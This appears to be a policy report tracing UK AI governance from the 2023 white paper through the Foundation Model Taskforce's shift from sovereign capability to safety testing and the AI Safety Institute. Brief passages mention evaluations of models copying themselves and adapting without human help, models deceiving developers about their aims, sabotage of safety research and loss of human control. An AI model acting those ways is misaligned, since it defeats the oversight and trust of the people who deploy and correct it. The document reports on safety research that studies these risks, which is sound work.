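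The speed of change was a better reason for caution. Researchers disagreed about how foundation models worked and what they could do, so a detailed safety law written in March 2023 might well have become outdated. The Ada Lovelace Institute saw speed as a reason to hurry, because companies had already put foundation models into search engines, office software and language-learning apps, and bad practices would be harder to undo by the time the British scheme was running in mid-2024.

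The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee gave a similar warning that August in an interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). According to SCL's *Science, Innovation and Technology Committee issues interim report on governance AI* (2023), MPs saw a growing need to keep regulation from falling "irretrievably behind" innovation. The law firm CMS, in *Governing AI in the UK*, read the report as acknowledging that the government's own approach carried this risk.

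The government replied in February 2024 that it would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". Until then it would rely on voluntary commitments and testing by its new AI Safety Institute. Seven leading companies had published their safety policies at Donelan's request, which suggests that voluntary measures can produce information quickly. They worked less well where interests clashed, as when a working group of AI developers and copyright holders failed to agree on a voluntary code. Ministers also conceded that competition between AI companies might not always serve the public.

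Uncertainty is also a poor reason to reject rules meant to reduce it. The Ada Lovelace Institute had proposed requiring developers of foundation models to report to the government, and DSIT had raised a version of this itself. Parliament could have required companies to report large training runs without first deciding how to make the resulting models safe.

Regulators' knowledge of their sectors helped in finance and medicines. Elsewhere, the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed out, sometimes no regulator had the relevant knowledge. No single body had clear oversight of AI in recruitment, in much of retail or in government departments' own work on benefits and tax fraud. Even expert regulators mostly saw a product at the point of sale or use, long after a developer had trained the model. Some regulators had told the government that they might lack the legal basis to consider the principles. The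 institute wanted a statutory duty, but warned that a regulator could satisfy a bare duty to "have regard" to the principles by stating that it had thought about them. It therefore proposed that regulators also report their progress to Parliament against set measures.

The UK government responded with money, coordination and a review of gaps in regulators' powers. It asked fourteen bodies to publish their plans for AI by 30 April 2024 and offered regulators £10 million to develop their expertise, or about £700,000 each if divided equally among the fourteen. The Ada Lovelace Institute had noted that regulation in fields such as civil aviation and nuclear power costs tens of millions of pounds a year or more. DSIT's AI staff, including the Safety Institute, had grown from about 20 to more than 160 during 2023, so most of the new expertise was in central government. Ministers also said they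 would require every department to publish information about the algorithms it used in making decisions. This would help a benefits claimant find out about a faulty chatbot but would not give anyone new power to stop it.

The most important change in the response concerned general-purpose models. Ministers still thought regulation by context was right for the large majority of AI systems, but they accepted that it might miss significant risks from the most capable ones and leave their developers unaccountable. They expected every country to need binding rules eventually. Britain's rules might apply to models above a threshold based on both training compute and tests of dangerous capabilities.

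Before legislating, ministers would have to find that existing safeguards and legal powers were inadequate, doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments, and be confident that a targeted law would greatly reduce the risk without unduly harming innovation or competition. A government could easily meet the first two conditions and still take years to meet the third.

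### Two lists of risks

The white paper and the Refresh came from the same government in the same month, but they are concerned with different dangers. DSIT illustrated the risks of AI with six invented cases:

- someone makes a pornographic deepfake of a real person
- an assistant recommends a dangerous activity that it found online
- a lender's software offers people worse terms because of their race or sex
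- household devices record private conversations
- AI-generated disinformation weakens trust in democracy
- hackers with little skill use a language model for phishing attacks

Only the last two would fit easily into the Refresh, where the danger comes mainly from hostile states and criminals. The first four usually harm individuals, and in several of them nobody intends any harm.

The division of work reinforced this difference. The Ministry of Defence already had its own principles for military AI, and DSIT was prepared to consider exemptions for regulators in national security. The white paper cites the Refresh for the task force on foundation models, whose purpose it describes as building British capability and reaping the benefits of the technology. The passage gives the task force no role in checking whether models are safe. By February 2024 ministers were sorting the risks of AI into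 harms to society, deliberate misuse and loss of human control. This scheme covered the concerns of both documents and added one that the Refresh had left out.

### The duty and the promised bill

The February 2024 response left the duty on regulators "under review". WiredGov reported that Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the Commons committee, welcomed the further detail about the government's plans. The Conservatives lost power that July without introducing the duty.

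In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the new Labour government committed to seeking appropriate legislation for the developers of the most powerful AI models. This was closer to the binding rules the Conservatives had considered in February than to the duty on regulators, but the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. By the end of 2025, ministers had not published a bill, and neither the duty nor any special obligations on leading developers had become law. The EU had passed its AI Act in 2024.

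Parliament later changed one law that the white paper relied on. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned in 2023 that the pending data protection bill would weaken the restrictions on decisions made entirely by computer. That bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, but Labour brought back much of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act lets organisations make more decisions entirely by computer, as long as people can contest them and ask for a human to intervene.

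## Sovereign capability and safety: how the Taskforce changed

In the white paper, ministers gave the foundation models task force no role in checking whether those models were safe. Less than three months later, safety research was its first job. Official texts of 13 March, 24 April and 18 June 2023 show how its purpose, funding and tasks changed.

### Three official accounts

In the Refresh, the UK government said it wanted Britain to be at the forefront of the technology behind ChatGPT and Google Bard. It planned a task force that would bring in experts from government and industry, report to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models". The task force would first write its own mission and recommend investments. Ministers announced no budget and did not mention safety in the passage about the task force.

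Six weeks later, on 24 April, the UK Government announced the money in a press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Ministers said they would spend it on infrastructure for foundation models and on buying AI for public services, and they hoped the purchases would create work for British developers. They expected the first pilots within six months. They modelled the taskforce on the pandemic's Vaccine Taskforce, which had ordered vaccines from several companies before anyone knew which would work.

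Safety was already a priority in April, when Michelle Donelan called the safety and reliability of AI systems the "greatest capability" Britain could develop. She reasoned that people and businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it. That is an argument for dependable products, and the release does not discuss catastrophes or loss of control.

By 18 June, the Taskforce's priorities had changed. The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced that Hogarth, an investor who had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018, would be its chair. His team would concentrate on safety research in the months before a global summit in Britain that autumn, and would advise on international safety standards. AI companies had promised the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. The budget was still £100 million, and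 ministers still spoke of growth and better public services, but the announcement no longer mentioned the pilots or procurement, or used the word "sovereign".

### What sovereign capability could mean

Ministers never defined sovereign capability, and readers filled the gap for themselves. The Next Web's *UK splashes £100M on designated AI taskforce* (2023) reported on 25 April that the Taskforce would develop foundation models, which ministers had not actually promised. At least four different abilities fit the phrase:

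- **Training a national model:** a public body or its contractor builds a large model from scratch, chooses the data and decides who may use it.
- **Owning compute:** the state pays for computers in Britain, as with the exascale project.
- **Adapting other developers' models:** British engineers take a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learnt in training, and retrain it for a particular job.
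- **Testing models:** officials can find out what a company's model is able to do without relying on the company's word.

These abilities protect a country against different risks. A national model would keep working if a foreign supplier raised its prices or withdrew its service. An adapted model offers much of the same protection, because weights are hard to withdraw once others have downloaded them, but Britain would depend on foreign developers for the next version. The ability to test models offers no protection of this kind, since a government with the best testers in the world could still run every public service on American software.

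Adapting a model is also far cheaper than training one. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a London company that publishes its models, told a Lords inquiry in September 2023 that his colleagues had retrained Llama 2, a large model from Meta, within days of its release. He said the result was, for a time, the best-performing open language model. He had a commercial interest in the argument, but the example shows that a British team could do useful work on a model it had not paid to train.

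### The case for a national model

The AI Council, a committee of outside experts that advised the government, had argued for a "national and sovereign" language model before the Taskforce existed, in a memo written no later than January 2023. Its members thought such a model would bring strategic advantage and commercial benefit, and leave Britain "less vulnerable" if the technology developed quickly.

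Adrian Joseph, BT's chief data and AI officer, made the argument to Parliament on 22 February, at a hearing recorded in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023). Tech Monitor reported that he described an AI arms race, called for a "BritGPT" and feared that Britain would lose out to the large technology companies. It also presented data security as a reason to build BritGPT. Hogarth later raised that point with peers, asking whether officials should send sensitive taxpayer data to a model run by Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, or to a system the government controls.

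Cost is the main objection. Brooks estimated, in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), that OpenAI had spent something like $100 million to train and develop GPT-4. The Taskforce's £100 million was worth about $125 million when ministers announced it, so it could have paid for roughly one such model, with little left to run, staff or replace it. At the same hearing, on 12 September, Hogarth said that investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion in a decade. He expected about ten models on GPT-4's scale to exist by the middle of 2024, so Britain might have spent the Taskforce's whole budget on a model when about ten like it already existed.

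The AI Council's insurance argument has a further weakness. A national model would be most valuable if AI advanced quickly, but that is also when a model trained once would go out of date fastest. The insurance would work only if the government kept paying for new models.

A government with more modest aims could still have paid for a useful model. Abu Dhabi had just funded an open model that, according to Brooks, rivalled GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT. A model of that standard might be good enough to handle confidential files, but it would give Britain no lead over its competitors. British officials could also adapt Abu Dhabi's model instead of building another, since it had been published.

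The Taskforce could not compete with the leading laboratories on £100 million, but Britain could have afforded more, and the decision not to spend it was political. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, told the same peers that £100 million over five years was "not a lot of money" when the national research funding body spent about £7 billion a year.

### From GPT-4 to the summit

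OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*), the day after ministers published the Refresh. An open letter dated 22 March, organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with catastrophic risks, asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. Neither event immediately changed British policy. In the white paper, which DSIT published a week after the letter's date, ministers called specific regulation of foundation models premature.

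Hogarth (2023) published his own warning, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, in the Financial Times on 13 April. According to Longreads (2023), he feared that God-like AI could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and might destroy humanity. He borrowed an example from Russell, in which the United Nations asks an AI system to make the oceans less acidic without harming fish. The system finds a catalyst that does this, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Hogarth wanted companies to cooperate, spend more on preventing such failures and accept some government oversight.

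On 24 May Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint statement, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", a phrase ministers had not used about AI in the Refresh. The companies agreed to work with the Taskforce. Six days later many AI researchers and the heads of the same three companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

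Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a visit to Washington. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* cites the experts' warning from the week before. On 12 June, Sunak (2023) said in *PM London Tech Week speech* that the Taskforce's £100 million meant Britain was giving "more funding to AI safety than any other government". Ministers had intended the same money for infrastructure and procurement seven weeks earlier.

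### Why ministers turned to safety

The official texts do not explain the change directly, so any account of it has to rely on timing and on what the people involved said later.

The explanation closest to the government's own is that ministers responded to evidence of risk. They began to speak of existential threats during a run of public warnings, and cited one of those warnings when they announced the summit. GPT-4 made the warnings easier to believe, though ministers had already seen it when they published the white paper. But the warnings were expert judgements that DSIT could not have tested. Hogarth says it employed one frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June. Ministers had also raised such risks before, in the National AI Strategy of 2021. The change in the spring of 2023 was that more eminent people, including the heads of the AI companies, were prepared to warn of them in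 public.

That single researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate in April to advise Donelan. Hogarth credited him with influencing many of Britain's efforts on AI safety. Matt Clifford, who chaired a new government agency for ambitious research, began advising Sunak and Donelan on the Taskforce, also in April, and later helped to prepare the summit. The new advisers therefore arrived at about the right time to have influenced the change. Hogarth cannot have caused it from inside government, because Sunak had announced the summit and redescribed the money before appointing him. Ministers also chose these people, and appointing Hogarth just after he had published an essay on slowing down AI suggests that they were already persuaded, or at least willing to be.

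Safety also offered Britain an affordable diplomatic role. Sunak wanted the country to be "the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and his officials said leaving the EU was an advantage because Britain could act faster alone. Verdict (2023) reported that when journalists in Washington asked why anyone would listen to a "mid-sized nation", he replied that Britain was a global leader in AI. The £100 million that would have bought one ageing model could instead make Britain the largest public funder of AI safety. But ministers had wanted to shape the world's technology rules since 2021, so this ambition alone does not explain a change in May 2023. A government interested only in prestige could also have held a summit without hiring a research team. Lawrence doubted that Britain had much influence and told peers it should work with Canada, because the United States could ignore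 either country alone.

Company influence is harder to assess. The heads of the three laboratories met Sunak shortly before the change. Their companies promised access to their models and had reason to prefer voluntary testing to law. OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices in May, and the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic praised the summit in the government's press release. Brooks complained that models from a handful of companies in the San Francisco area were getting public attention at the expense of open developers such as his own employer. In February 2024 a Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024).

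No document shows the companies asking for the Taskforce's new purpose, however, and independent tests could embarrass them. Their influence is easier to see in the terms of access to their models. Access depended on their goodwill, and The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what they had agreed to share. The public warnings best explain the timing of the change, while diplomacy and cost help explain why ministers responded with research and a summit.

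### The Frontier AI Taskforce

On 7 September 2023 the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that the most capable systems might help people carry out cyberattacks or create biological threats, and that a neutral body should test them so that companies were not "marking their own homework". The new name excluded most foundation models, since many of them are small or much less capable than the leading ones.

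Five days later, Hogarth told the Lords that the job was to build "state capacity", meaning the government's own ability to understand a technology and act on it. He compared AI with embryo research, where Britain could write sensible rules because universities and public bodies already had the expertise. In AI, many of the best academics had left for private companies.

Baroness Harding pointed out that the advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Its seven members included the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a practising family doctor and Bengio. She also asked whether the Taskforce had given up on creating opportunities for Britain. Hogarth denied it and called this "a sequencing challenge". He said he would deal with threats to national security first and build up other work alongside. He had so far spent the money mainly on recruiting researchers, he said,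 some of whom could earn ten times as much in the private sector. Lawrence, who had advised government for seven years, was annoyed by the suggestion that it had lacked expertise, and thought ministers were overlooking academic programmes they already funded.

Hogarth also answered questions about his investments. He and DSIT's most senior official had reviewed them all, and he had agreed to sell holdings that conflicted with the unpaid post. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the inquiry, suggested that DSIT publish the details, and he welcomed the idea.

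The Taskforce measured its growth by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. The total rose from 3 years in June to 50 in early September and 150 by 30 October, according to the second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023). This total measures recruitment, not the quality of the tests, and hiring a few senior professors can raise it quickly. Hogarth told the Lords that the 50 years belonged to ten people. They included the research director, Yarin Gal of Oxford. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October.

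Outside organisations supplied much of the remaining expertise. There were 11 partners by the end of October, among them:

- ARC Evals, which had tested whether models from OpenAI and Anthropic could copy themselves and adapt without human help
- Trail of Bits, a security company studying how frontier models might affect cyberattacks
- Apollo Research, which looks for models that deceive their developers about their aims
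- the Collective Intelligence Project, which worked on tests for effects on society

The Taskforce also partnered with Faculty, a British company that OpenAI had appointed that spring to help customers use its products. This was at least a possible conflict of interest for a body that wanted to be a neutral tester.

The second report contains plans and appointments but no test results. The Frontier AI Taskforce was saving its first findings for ten-minute demonstrations at the summit on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. It had also helped DSIT and the University of Bristol establish the supercomputer Isambard-AI, so it had not abandoned sovereign compute. Sunak had announced access to the companies' models in June, and the Taskforce wrote in September that the companies had committed to "deep model access", but at the end of October it was still working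 with them to secure it. Neither report mentions the public-service pilots that ministers had expected by then.

### The AI Security Institute

Sunak announced on 26 October 2023 that an AI Safety Institute (AISI) would continue the Taskforce's work, and launched it at the summit in November. It had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024). Labour renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, but it still studies loss of control as well as crime and national security. The UK Government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes public funding for research on unintended autonomous behaviour and loss of control. AISI published its first report on trends in frontier AI in 2025, drawing on two years of tests. In 2026 it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated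 multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish, and it also examined whether models would sabotage safety research. The aim of sovereign capability was pursued outside AISI. On 2 February 2024, in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), peers asked the government to explore a sovereign language model, perhaps by commissioning outside developers. The Stack later reported that Lord Tarassenko thought this "pointless" because large technology companies were already so far ahead. Ministers have since applied the word "sovereign" mainly to public supercomputers, such as the one in Edinburgh, and to support for British AI companies, for which Labour created a Sovereign AI Unit in 2025.
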